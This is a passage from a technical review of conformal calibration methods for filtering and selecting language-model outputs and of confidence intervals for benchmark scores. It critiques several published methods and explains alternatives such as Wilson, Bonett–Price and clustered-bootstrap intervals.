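In the second experiment, which is closer to real use, Pang and colleagues held out one query at a time, calibrated on the others and applied the threshold to the held-out batch. Coverage was within one percentage point of the target on four configurations, but it was too low by 6.0 points on NQ-Open and by 2.1 points on the version with a different model.

They attribute the shortfall to small batches with little variety, whose scores are nearly tied. But ties can only raise coverage, because the filter accepts every score equal to the threshold. Small batches can't be the cause either, since the guarantee holds for batches of any size.

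Batch-UCP could not have produced this result on any data. Let λ′ be the smallest threshold such that at most a fraction α of the scores from all 60 queries exceed it. A threshold calibrated on any 59 of the queries is at least λ′, by the same comparison as in the proof of Batch-UCP. Each held-out query therefore loses no more responses than it would at λ′, so the average loss over the 60 queries is at most α. This holds even if the queries are not exchangeable.

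Small departures from the procedure don't explain the gap either. Resampling 16 scores per query would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points at a 95% target. Using the 95th percentile of the pool without correcting for the number of queries would lower the minimum coverage only to 93.4%. If the researchers had tested on only 40 of the 60 queries, the minimum would be 92.5%. The reported 88.98% suggests that they set the threshold in some other way.

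A likely candidate is the way they computed the threshold. According to their description of the experiment, they resampled each batch's scores, computed a quantile for each batch and then pooled these quantiles into one threshold. The theorem instead requires pooling the scores first and taking a single quantile. The description doesn't specify how they combined the quantiles, but the obvious way is to average them, and the theorem does not cover an average.

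Averaging the batch quantiles can fail badly when queries differ. Suppose eight of ten calibration batches have a 90% quantile of 0.2, and nearly all the responses in the other two score about 0.9. The average quantile is 0.34. If new queries come in the same proportions, this threshold accepts almost all responses to eight queries in ten and almost none to the other two, so coverage is about 80%. BB-UCP's actual rule would put the threshold near 0.9 and meet the target.

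Averaging also gives a threshold that is too low when batches are small, even if all queries are alike. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The 95th percentile of a resample of 16 scores is its largest score, which is lower than the batch's largest score 36% of the time. The threshold averages about 0.91 over many batches, so coverage is about 91%. With batches of 150, the same calculation gives about 94%. In the results, coverage likewise falls clearly short only in the two configurations with 16 responses per question. Pang and colleagues recommend larger batches, which would help if they averaged quantiles, but pooling the scores would fix the problem without any extra responses.

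### Noise that passes the filter

Rejected responses had a higher median severity than accepted ones in all six configurations. The difference was largest on NQ-Open, which Pang and colleagues take as a sign that the filter works best on the hardest data, but temperature may be a simpler explanation. At a temperature of 0.1, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so injected gibberish stands out and probably makes up most of what the filter rejects. At 1.3, the filter is more likely to also reject the model's own unusual answers, which may be no worse than its other answers.

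A large difference between rejected and accepted responses also doesn't mean the user sees much better answers. Elsewhere in the paper, Pang and colleagues define the reduction in severity as the median of the whole batch minus the median of the accepted responses, which is closer to what a user would notice. This reduction has to be small when the filter removes few responses. For example, removing the eight worst of 150 moves the median by only four places in the sorted list.

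The high acceptance rate also limits how much noise the filter can remove. If 25 of 100 responses are noise and the filter accepts 95, it removes at most five of the 25, so at least 20 of the 95 accepted responses (21%) are still noise. On HotpotQA, where 40% of the responses were noise, at least 37% of the accepted ones are noise. A better score could not lower these minimums unless the filter also accepted fewer responses.

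This happened because the calibration batches contained the same noise, so the filter was set to accept most of it. Someone who wants to catch gibberish or off-topic text should calibrate on responses without it. The 95% acceptance rate would then apply to the model's normal responses, and the filter could reject all of the noise if the score separates it from them well enough.

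## Calibrating a cheap signal against an expensive measure of quality

Batch-UCP and BB-UCP need no judgments of quality, so their guarantees cover only how typical a response is. A user who can pay experts to judge a few hundred past outputs can also seek a guarantee about quality. The user computes a cheap signal for each of these outputs, such as the agreement between samples, and compares it with the experts' judgments. The user can then set a threshold on the signal so that outputs that pass usually meet a chosen standard, and screen new outputs with the signal alone.

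Two methods of this kind are both called conformal alignment, where "alignment" only means that an output meets the chosen standard. One takes the answers to a group of questions and selects which to release. The other sets how strictly to filter the responses to each question, and it relies on an assumption that its main example does not satisfy.

### Selecting answers from a group of questions

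A coverage figure is little help to someone who acts only on some of a model's outputs. Prediction sets may cover the right answer 90% of the time overall and far less often among the cases that the user picks out. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, therefore make a promise about the outputs that the system releases. Given one output for each of m new queries, they limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of bad outputs among those released:

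$$\mathrm{FDR}=E\!\left[\frac{\text{number of bad outputs released}}{\max(\text{number of outputs released},\,1)}\right]\le\alpha .$$

The method has five steps:

1. Split the judged outputs at random into a training set and a calibration set of n outputs.
2. On the training set, fit a small model that predicts from the cheap signals how likely an output is to be good.
3. Use this model to score the calibration outputs and the new ones.
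4. For each new output j, count the bad calibration outputs that scored at least as high. The conformal p-value is

$$p_j=\frac{1+\#\{\text{bad calibration outputs scoring at least as high as } j\}}{n+1}.$$

5. Sort the m p-values and find the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most αk/m. Release the k outputs with the smallest p-values, or nothing if there is no such k.

Step 5 is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to test many hypotheses at once. Suppose there are 99 calibration outputs, and four new outputs have p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.31. The first p-value means that no bad calibration output scored as high as the first new output, and the last means that 30 scored as high as the fourth. With alpha at 0.1, the limits for the four p-values are 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. The third is the largest p-value within its limit, so the system releases the first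 three outputs.

This works because the probability that a new output is bad and has a p-value of at most t is itself at most t. A bad new output gets such a p-value only if it ranks among the top t(n + 1) bad outputs, counting itself and the calibration set. At most t(n + 1) of the n + 1 outputs can rank that high, and under exchangeability each is equally likely to do so. Among m new outputs, the expected number that are bad and have a p-value of at most t is therefore at most mt. At the cut-off t = αk/m, this bound is αk, a fraction α of the k outputs released.

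In the example, if we release three outputs, we expect at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 of them to be bad, or 6.7%. Releasing all four would raise this bound to 31%. This argument is only a sketch, because the cut-off itself depends on the p-values, but Gui and colleagues prove the exact result for scores without ties, and adding a little random noise can break any ties.

The guarantee averages over groups of queries, and a group from which the system releases nothing counts as having no errors. If a model got every answer wrong, the system could still release answers from one group in ten. For a group of one, where the guarantee is weakest, the rule releases any output with a p-value of at most 0.1, so it would release about one in ten of the answers from a model that is always wrong. The method suits a hospital's daily batch of scans better than a chatbot that has to answer each question as it arrives.

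A small calibration set also makes the selection crude. With n calibration outputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the system releases either no outputs or at least m/(α(n + 1)) of the m new ones. For 500 new outputs, that minimum is 50 with 99 calibration outputs and α = 0.1, and 323 with 30 calibration outputs and α = 0.05.

### Trivia questions and X-ray reports

Gui and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA with two models that are now out of date, OPT-13B (2022) and LLaMA-2-13B-chat (2023). They counted an answer as good if its word overlap with a reference answer was at least 0.3. A logistic regression combined several signals of quality, most of them computed from 20 sampled answers per question. The signals included semantic entropy, several measures of similarity between the samples, and the model's own P(True) rating. Each run selected from 500 new questions.

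Averaged over 500 runs, the false discovery rate stayed at or below every target from 5% to 95%. At the 5% target, the system released about half of LLaMA-2's correct answers and almost none of OPT's. About half of OPT's answers were wrong, compared with at most a quarter of LLaMA-2's.

For comparison, they also used the P(True) rating without calibration, releasing every answer rated 1 − α or higher. This missed the target and still released fewer of the correct answers than their method did. When they trained the predictor on one signal at a time, P(True) was among the least informative signals and word overlap between the samples was among the most informative. Increasing the number of judged questions from 100 to 2,000 made the results more stable but only slightly raised the share of correct answers released, mostly at strict targets. They conclude that a few hundred judged questions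 are enough.

The second test used chest X-ray reports written by a small model that Gui and colleagues had fine-tuned for the task. A report counted as good if an automatic labeller gave it and a radiologist's report the same result on at least 12 of 14 labels. The FDR again stayed within the target, though the system released a smaller share of the good reports than it had of the good trivia answers. A released report can still disagree with the radiologist's on two labels, and the researchers acknowledge that the labeller sometimes disagrees with a person. A hospital that wanted a guarantee about what doctors care about would have to calibrate on doctors' own judgments.

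### One threshold for every question

The Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off depends on the whole group, so whether one answer is kept can depend on the others. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) instead fixes a single uncertainty threshold in advance. For each candidate threshold, it counts the calibration answers that would be kept and how many of those are wrong. It computes a 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate by the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for counts of this kind. If 12 of 200 kept answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 6% and the limit is just under 10%. *COIN* chooses the loosest threshold whose limit is at most alpha.

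The intended guarantee is that, with 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, the long-run error rate among kept answers is at most alpha. This is closer than the FDR to what most users want, because it concerns the one system they deploy and works for questions that arrive one at a time.

The paper's formal rule accepts a threshold only if the limit is at most alpha there and at every stricter threshold. Taken literally, this rule would never accept a threshold, because the strictest ones keep hardly any answers and the limit cannot fall to 10% with fewer than 29 answers, even if all are correct. The implementation, as the paper describes it, drops the requirement on stricter thresholds and takes the loosest threshold that passes, which makes it more likely that a bad threshold will pass by luck. A sound version would fix a starting point and a list of looser thresholds beforehand,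 test them in order and stop at the first failure. As with learn-then-test, this needs no correction for the number of thresholds.

In the experiments, COIN scored much higher than the method of Gui, Jin and Ren at keeping correct answers, but the scoring rule probably explains part of the gap. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, COIN scored 85% and the older method 49%, with Qwen2.5-14B and an error limit of 15%. Wang and colleagues gave a trial a score of zero whenever the error rate on the test questions exceeded the limit. The older method holds the error rate to the limit only on average, so it probably went slightly over in many trials and scored zero in them.

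Another result supports this explanation. With Vicuna-13B and a limit of 25%, a variant using Hoeffding's inequality scored 92%, while the Clopper–Pearson version scored 79%. Hoeffding's bound is never lower than the Clopper–Pearson bound, so the Hoeffding variant can't keep more answers on the same data. Its higher score must come from fewer trials being set to zero. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method keeps more correct answers at the same average error rate.

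A simpler rule is to take the loosest threshold at which the error rate among the kept calibration answers is at most alpha, with no confidence limit at all. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* shows that this nearly works if the threshold is stable. Let K be the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the sorted list of confidence scores when one question drops out of the data. For alpha below 0.5, the expected number of wrong answers released, as a share of all questions, exceeds α times the share released by at most

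$$\frac{2(1-\alpha)E[K]}{n+1}.$$

The bootstrap can estimate the average of K. If that average is 5, with 999 calibration questions and alpha at 0.1, the excess is at most 0.9 percentage points. Bounding the error rate among released answers requires dividing this excess by the share of questions answered, a step the paper's corollary omits. If the system answers half of the questions, the bound is 11.8% rather than 10.9%.

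### Filtering each batch until it passes a test

The other conformal alignment method comes from Pang and colleagues and works on batches of responses. A strictness τ between 0 and 1 controls the filter, which keeps every response whose agreement with the rest of its batch is above τ. Agreement here is 1 minus the Gram-matrix score. The user also chooses a quality test that a filtered batch either passes or fails, for example that no response left in it has a severity above 0.3. Calibration takes three steps:

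1. For each of J past batches, use the severities to find the lowest strictness at which the batch passes:

$$S_j=\min\{\tau : \text{batch } j \text{ passes at strictness } \tau\}.$$

2. Sort these J values and take the Kth smallest as the working strictness τ̂, where K is (1 − α)(J + 1) rounded up. If K is J + 1, set τ̂ to 1.
3. Filter every new batch at τ̂, using agreement alone.

Under the theorem, a new batch then passes the test with probability at least 1 − α if the batches are exchangeable and any batch that passes at one strictness also passes at every higher one. The second condition means that the new batch passes at τ̂ exactly when its lowest passing strictness is at most τ̂. The bound then follows from the rank argument used in split conformal prediction.

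Labelling takes more work than in the method of Gui, Jin and Ren, which needs one judgment per query. Here every response in a calibration batch needs a severity, so 19 batches of 20 responses require 380 severities but count as only 19 data points.

The test that Pang and colleagues use compares tail averages. The tail average at level q, which is known in finance as conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the mean of the worst 1 − q share of the values. For ten responses and q = 0.8, it is the mean of the two highest severities. A batch passes if the responses removed have a tail average at least d higher than the responses kept:

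$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(\text{removed})-\mathrm{CVaR}_q(\text{kept})\ge d .$$

The tail average suits cases where a few severe errors matter more than many slight ones. But the test measures improvement rather than quality. If the removed responses have a tail average of 0.95 and the kept ones 0.80, the batch passes when the required margin is 0.1, even though the responses the user receives are still bad. A batch of flawless responses fails because removing some of them can't improve it.

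### Why a batch can stop passing

The tail-average test doesn't necessarily satisfy the theorem's second assumption, although Pang and colleagues argue that it does because the kept set only shrinks as strictness rises. Suppose three responses have severities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, in order of rising agreement, and q is so low that the tail average covers all of them.

| Removed | Kept | Tail average of removed | Tail average of kept | Gap |
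|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

With a margin of 0.1, this batch passes after one removal and fails after two. Calibration records the lower strictness. If the other batches raise τ̂ to the higher strictness, the batch fails, yet the proof counts it as a pass. Even a perfect agreement score would have this problem. If the severities were 1, 0 and 0 in order of rising agreement, the gap would still fall from 1 to 0.5.

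The assumption does hold when the tail average covers only the single worst response in each group. Removing more responses can then only raise the highest severity among those removed and lower the highest among those kept. This requires the tail to be at most the worst 6.7% of responses in a batch of 16, or 0.67% in a batch of 150. The assumption also holds for some tests that use only the kept responses, such as a limit on their highest severity or on how many of them are bad. It fails for a limit on their average severity, because removing a good response raises the average.

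A user can keep the gap test by fixing the calibration. For each past batch, the user records the lowest strictness at which the batch passes and also passes at every higher strictness. A batch counts as passing if the filter removes everything in it. The theorem then applies, but the filter will often be stricter and may return nothing.

Another option is to accept that passing doesn't persist and allow for the extra error. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, study the usual rule of conformal risk control when the user picks from a grid of M settings and the loss can go up or down between them. For n independent calibration examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss exceeds α by at most

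$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M)}{2n}}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\log(2M)}} .$$

With 100 settings, this excess is 0.056 for 1,000 examples and 0.018 for 10,000. The user can subtract it from alpha and calibrate to the stricter target. Doubling the number of settings to 200 adds little, because the excess depends on that number only through its logarithm. The excess arises because, among many settings, a bad one may look good on the calibration data by chance. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that for this rule, no bound that covers every such loss can shrink at a faster rate.

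In the batch setting, each batch counts as one example and has a loss of 1 if it fails the test. With 60 batches, as in most of the experiments by Pang and colleagues, the excess could be as large as 0.23, which makes a target of 0.1 unattainable. About 1,300 batches would reduce the excess to 0.05. The bound also requires the last setting on the grid to meet the target on average, whereas ordinary conformal risk control requires it to meet the target on every example.

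In their companion paper on conformal risk control, Pang and colleagues avoid the problem by using a different loss, which equals the response's badness if the system releases it and 0 otherwise. A stricter filter releases fewer responses, so it can't increase the loss. The signal can be the Gram-matrix score or a judge model's rating, and only calibration needs reference answers. But the method bounds the share of all responses that are both released and bad. If the limit is 5% and the filter releases one response in ten, half of the released responses may be bad.

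### Batches that never pass

Some batches fail the gap test at every strictness. The simplest example is a batch whose responses all have the same severity, so the gap is always zero. If severity depended only on whether an answer was right, the insurer's 90 questions on which all ten responses agreed would produce batches of this kind.

Pang and colleagues record a strictness of 1 for batches that fail at every strictness. No agreement score exceeds 1, so at that setting the filter removes everything. If noticeably more than a fraction α of the calibration batches never pass, τ̂ is 1 and the user receives nothing for any query. In the proof, every new batch then counts as a pass because its recorded strictness cannot exceed 1, but the batches that fail at every strictness still fail. If 30% of batches can never pass, no choice of τ̂ can raise the pass rate above 70%.

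The theorem holds again if returning nothing counts as a pass, just as an empty answer satisfies the guarantee of no false claims. The user then needs to know how often the filter returns nothing. Counting the calibration batches that never pass helps before choosing alpha, because a high count means the test is unsuitable, no matter how good the signal is.

### Does calibrating on quality give a better filter?

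Experiment III used the same six configurations and injected noise as the tests of BB-UCP. Pang and colleagues held out one query's batch at a time, found the lowest passing strictness for each of the other batches, and applied the resulting τ̂ to the held-out batch. They set out to compare the pass rate with 1 − α, but their summary table gives only reductions in severity, so it doesn't test the theorem.

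The next table compares these reductions with those of Experiment II, in which BB-UCP set its threshold without quality labels. Each reduction is the median severity of the removed responses minus that of the kept ones. The second and third columns give the median over five error levels, and the last gives the range.

| Configuration | BB-UCP, no labels | Conformal alignment | Range for conformal alignment |
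|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.209 | 0.206 | 0.151 to 0.253 |
| NQ-Open, different model | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.086 to 0.144 |
| ASQA | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.071 to 0.109 |
| AmbigQA | 0.072 | 0.075 | 0.056 to 0.094 |
| HotpotQA | 0.067 | 0.068 | 0.052 to 0.086 |
| AmbigQA, high temperature | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.039 to 0.067 |

The two methods never differ by more than 0.003, far less than the effect of changing the error level. On this evidence, the quality labels did not improve the filter.

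The labels used in conformal alignment could hardly have produced a better filter than BB-UCP's, because both methods rank responses by the same Gram-matrix score and apply one threshold to all queries. Any filter that conformal alignment can produce is therefore also available to BB-UCP at some other error level. Here the labels only let the user measure what a given threshold achieves, which is valuable only if the test is sound and someone reports the pass rate. Labels can produce a better filter when they are used to build the signal itself, as in the method of Gui, Jin and Ren, where a trained predictor combines several signals.

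The comparison is limited because the same alpha doesn't make the two methods equally strict. Alpha is the share of ordinary responses rejected in one experiment and the share of batches that fail the test in the other. The summary tables also omit how many responses conformal alignment kept, so readers can't tell whether one method removed more responses than the other to achieve the same reduction.

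### Human judgments of the worst outputs

An average can hide rare harms. Suppose people rate a model's replies to 1,000 prompts, one reply each, for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and give 50 replies 0.8 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.04, but the tail average over the worst 10% of prompts is 0.4. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, calibrate a machine's toxicity scores so that a tail average of human ratings stays below a limit. They take the tail average over prompts, whereas Pang and colleagues take it over the responses to one prompt.

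For each calibration prompt, the model generates candidate replies, and people rate every one. The filter keeps the candidates with a machine score below a threshold λ, and the prompt's loss is the worst human rating among them, or 0 if none remain. Raising λ can only add candidates, so the loss never falls, however poorly the machine scores match the human ratings. The user picks the largest λ for which an upper confidence limit on the tail average of the loss is within the target at that λ and at every smaller one. Because the loss is the worst rating among the kept candidates, the system may then return any of them.

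The strength of the guarantee depends on how the user computes the confidence limit. In the introduction, Chen and colleagues promise guarantees for finite samples, but the version they recommend uses a normal approximation, and its theorem holds only as the number of prompts goes to infinity. They also test two older bounds that are valid for any number of prompts, but these cover every possible weighting of the tail at once, so they are stricter than necessary for any single weighting.

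The experiment used Llama 2 7B to generate 40 replies to each of 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from web text. Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, replaced the human raters, and versions of it retrained on skewed data supplied the machine scores. All three confidence limits kept the tail average within the target on held-out prompts, and the recommended one came closest to it. This is good evidence that the statistical method works, but real raters disagree with classifiers in ways that a retrained copy may not reproduce. Human ratings would also be expensive, because calibration used 6,000 prompts with up to 32 candidates each, which could require 192,000 ratings.

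When deployed, the procedure that takes the least computation is to sample replies one at a time and return the first with a machine score below the threshold. The paper sets no limit on the number of attempts, but the guarantee requires one. Calibration counted a prompt with no candidate below the threshold as harmless because the system would decline to answer it. If the deployed system keeps sampling until a reply passes, it will answer those prompts too, and calibration did not include their risk. The system should stop after as many attempts as there were candidates per prompt in calibration.

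Chen and colleagues varied the rank correlation between the machine scores and the simulated human ratings from 0.57 to 0.78. The tail average stayed within the target throughout, but the system needed to sample fewer replies to find one it could return when the correlation was higher.

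## Putting an interval on a model's average score

Anyone choosing a model needs to know its average performance, such as its accuracy on a test, its mean rating from a judge model or its average lead over a rival. These averages come from a limited number of questions, and an interval shows how far each might be from the average over all questions of the same kind. All intervals in this section are at the 95% level.

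### The percentile bootstrap and its correction

For a 95% interval, the percentile bootstrap takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled averages as its two ends. If the resampled results are skewed or off-centre, these percentiles can be the wrong ones. The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa, chooses others. As Mitra (2026), in *Spark-LLM-Eval*, describes it, the correction uses two numbers:

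1. The bias correction, z₀, comes from the share of resampled results that are below the original result. The user converts this share to a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% gives a z₀ of 0.
2. The acceleration, a, allows for skew. The user leaves out each question in turn, recomputes the average and measures how lopsided these results are.

The lower percentile then becomes

$$\alpha_1=\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0-1.96}{1-a(z_0-1.96)}\right),$$

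where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given point. The upper percentile uses +1.96 in place of −1.96. If 45% of the resampled results are below the original and a is 0, the interval runs from the 1.4th to the 95.6th percentile.

### Ten right out of ten

If a model answers all ten questions on a test correctly, every resample also consists of ten correct answers, so the percentile bootstrap gives an interval from 100% to 100%. BCa doesn't help, because every percentile of the resampled scores is 100%. The textbook formula, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, also gives an interval of zero width because the estimated standard error is zero. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 80% would get all ten right about 11% of the time.

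The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true accuracies are compatible with the result. For each candidate accuracy θ, it uses the standard error that θ itself implies, and it keeps θ if the observed accuracy θ̂ is within 1.96 of these standard errors:

$$|\hat\theta-\theta|\le z\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}},\qquad z=1.96 .$$

Solving for θ gives

$$\frac{\hat\theta+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} .$$

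With ten out of ten, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²), or 10/13.84, so the interval runs from about 72% to 100%.

A Bayesian interval gives a similar answer. If all accuracies are equally likely before the test, then after s correct answers out of n, the accuracy follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s. For ten out of ten, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from 71.5% to 99.8%.

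### How badly small tests fail

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the bootstrap and the textbook formula also gave zero-width intervals for some models' real results on a mathematics competition with 15 problems. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the textbook formula for large samples. They also simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, for which they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap interval also contained it less than 95% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every test size.

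This simulation favours the Bayesian interval somewhat, because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian interval still generally did at least as well as the textbook one. They recommend against the textbook formula for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, but deliberately set no exact cut-off.

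In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared more methods while building evalstats, a software package for analysing small evaluations. Arawjo simulated pass/fail results, continuous scores from 0 to 1 and ratings from 1 to 5. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals from Arawjo's recommended method and from the percentile bootstrap contained the true value, averaged over many simulated distributions.

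| Type of score | Recommended method | Its coverage, 15 items | Its coverage, 100 items | Bootstrap, 15 items | Bootstrap, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, one model | Wilson | 95.6% | 94.6% | 69.4% | 91.4% |
| Continuous, one model | Logit-t | 95.4% | 95.1% | 86.2% | 94.0% |
| Ratings, one model | Logit-t | 96.1% | 95.2% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| Pass/fail, difference between two models | Bonett–Price | 99.2% | 96.7% | 62.9% | 88.6% |
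| Continuous, difference | Logit-t | 95.1% | 95.0% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Ratings, difference | Normal-inverse-gamma | 95.3% | 95.1% | 91.3% | 94.6% |

The logit-t interval stretches the score scale near its ends before applying the usual formula, so the interval can't extend past the highest or lowest possible score. The normal-inverse-gamma interval is Bayesian and starts from a weak assumption about the average and the spread.

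The bootstrap does fail here, but the 69.4% figure depends on the mix of simulated cases. Seven of the 12 simulated pass rates were at most 10% or at least 90%, where the bootstrap does worst. With a pass rate of 98%, all 15 items pass about 74% of the time, and the interval is then a single point that misses the true value. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, the bootstrap's coverage for pass/fail scores was 85.5% with 15 items and 95.3% with 100. For a very strong or very weak model on a short test, coverage is closer to the simulated figure.

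BCa made little difference in Arawjo's measurements. For pass/fail scores, its coverage was 67.8% with 15 items, slightly worse than the percentile bootstrap, and 92.9% with 100 items, slightly better. Mitra, however, states that BCa has better coverage than the percentile method.

The bootstrap is therefore of little use for an ordinary average. Other methods are more accurate on small tests, and the textbook formula gives nearly the same interval with less work on large ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the statistic or the sampling scheme is complicated.

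One such statistic is the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of positive items that the model flags. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 were also too narrow on small tests. Their alternative is to count the four possible outcomes (true and false positives, true and false negatives), add one to each count and draw thousands of sets of outcome probabilities from the corresponding Dirichlet distribution. Computing F1 for each draw gives a Bayesian interval.

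### What to resample

Test results often contain several scores that belong together. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 60 questions and samples 16 responses to each, and two responses to the same question have a correlation of 0.5 in whether they are correct. There are 960 responses, but they carry less information than 960 independent ones. The design effect measures how much the dependence inflates the variance of the average. In the form that *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses, with m responses per question, it is

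$$1+(m-1)\times\text{correlation}=1+15\times0.5=8.5 .$$

Dividing 960 by 8.5 gives an effective sample size of about 113. If accuracy is 70%, treating all 960 responses as independent gives a margin of about 3 percentage points, while the correct margin is about 8.

The bootstrap should therefore resample questions. Each time it draws a question, it includes all 16 responses, and a question drawn twice counts as two questions. Because every question has the same number of responses, the user can also average each question's 16 scores first and resample the 60 averages. Either way, the interval has the small-sample problems of a 60-item test, even though there are 960 responses.

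The same rule applies to other kinds of groups. When several questions share a passage, the user should resample passages. When each turn of a chat is scored, *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) recommends resampling whole conversations, which preserves the dependence between turns without requiring a model of it.

The effect of grouping varies widely between tests. Miller compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for it, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted standard error was three times as large, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the adjustment added only about 10%. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research ideas, comparisons came in groups of six that shared the same background literature. Resampling these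 groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the most common ranking of the models.

Large groups of questions can increase the variance even when the questions within each group are barely correlated. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 860 per subject. For one pair of closely ranked models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* estimates a within-subject correlation of only 0.0002 in the difference between their scores, which still raises the variance by 19%. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new subjects should resample subjects, while one who cares only about these 14 can keep them fixed and resample the questions within each.

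Even the right kind of resampling can be unstable when there are few groups. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examined whether a prompt's framing affects models' behaviour, using 20 items with 84 responses each. For harmful responses, which were rare, the large-sample test gave a p-value of 0.025 and the bootstrap gave 0.18. Some resamples had so little variation in harmful responses that their standard errors were unreliable. The study relies on the smaller p-value, but a large-sample test may also be unreliable with only 20 items.

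Bowyer and colleagues found that the textbook formula also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests when it was adjusted for groups of questions. They recommend a Bayesian model in which each group has its own accuracy, drawn from a distribution around the model's overall accuracy. In their simulations, it was the only method to reach the target coverage at every sample size, but they generated the data from the same Bayesian model.

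Miller advises against the practice of lowering the sampling temperature to zero to reduce noise, which makes the model always give its most likely answer. Suppose that on a true/false test, the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, it gets every question with a chance above 0.5 right and every other question wrong. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single sampled answer at the normal temperature. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't reduce the noise, and it prevents repeated sampling from doing so.

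### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, their scores usually rise and fall together, because some questions are hard for both. A paired comparison removes this shared variation:

$$\text{variance of the difference}=\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n},$$

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two models' scores and r is the correlation between them. If the standard deviations are equal and r is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller works through this case and reports a reduction of one third, but the formula gives one half.) It is as if the test had twice as many questions.

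A paired bootstrap draws one set of questions, computes both models' averages on it and subtracts one from the other. Drawing separate sets for the two models would bring back the variation that pairing removes. With more than two models, all should share the same draws. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, does this for six models, with 10,000 draws of 489 groups of related questions.

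Pairing doesn't solve the small-sample problem. Suppose models A and B get the same result on 16 of 20 pass/fail questions, and only A is right on the other four. Every resampled difference is then zero or in A's favour, and the percentile bootstrap gives an interval from 5 to 40 percentage points, which suggests that A is better. But if the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that is right when their results differ, and the same model would be right on all four questions one time in eight.

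The Bonett–Price interval adds two imaginary questions, one that only A gets right and one that only B gets right, and then applies the usual formula. Here it runs from about −2 to 39 points, which includes zero, so A may not be better than B. In Arawjo's simulations, its worst-case coverage was 91.7%, slightly better than the 89.0% for the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose for paired results.

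Comparing many options makes errors more likely. Arawjo had a small model sort 120 support tickets with each of eight prompts, then repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets to simulate a short test. Choosing the prompt with the highest score on those 20 tickets gave a suboptimal prompt 43% of the time. Eight prompts make 28 pairs, so Arawjo widened each interval with the Šidák correction, which aims to make all 28 intervals correct 95% of the time. At least one of the 28 still missed the true difference in about 90% of draws with bootstrap intervals, compared with 0.6% with Bonett–Price intervals.

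The drawback of this reliability was that the Bonett–Price intervals ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws with 20 tickets. With 80 tickets, they did so in 97%.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

So far, this section has treated the scores as correct. If they come from a judge model, the average may be wrong even with a very large sample. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the mix of "yes" and "no" verdicts in the examples shown to a judge. On NExT-QA, a set of questions about videos, examples skewed towards "yes" raised measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points, although the answers were the same. An interval computed from the judge's scores alone does not account for this error, and would narrow around the wrong value as the sample grew.

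*Prediction-powered inference* estimates the judge's error from a small set of human labels and subtracts it. People label n randomly chosen responses, and the judge scores these and N others. With Y for the human label and f for the judge's score, the corrected average is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(X_j)-Y_j\big),$$

where X̃ᵢ are the unlabelled responses and Xⱼ the labelled ones. For pass/fail verdicts, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased for any n and N. The interval from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, is

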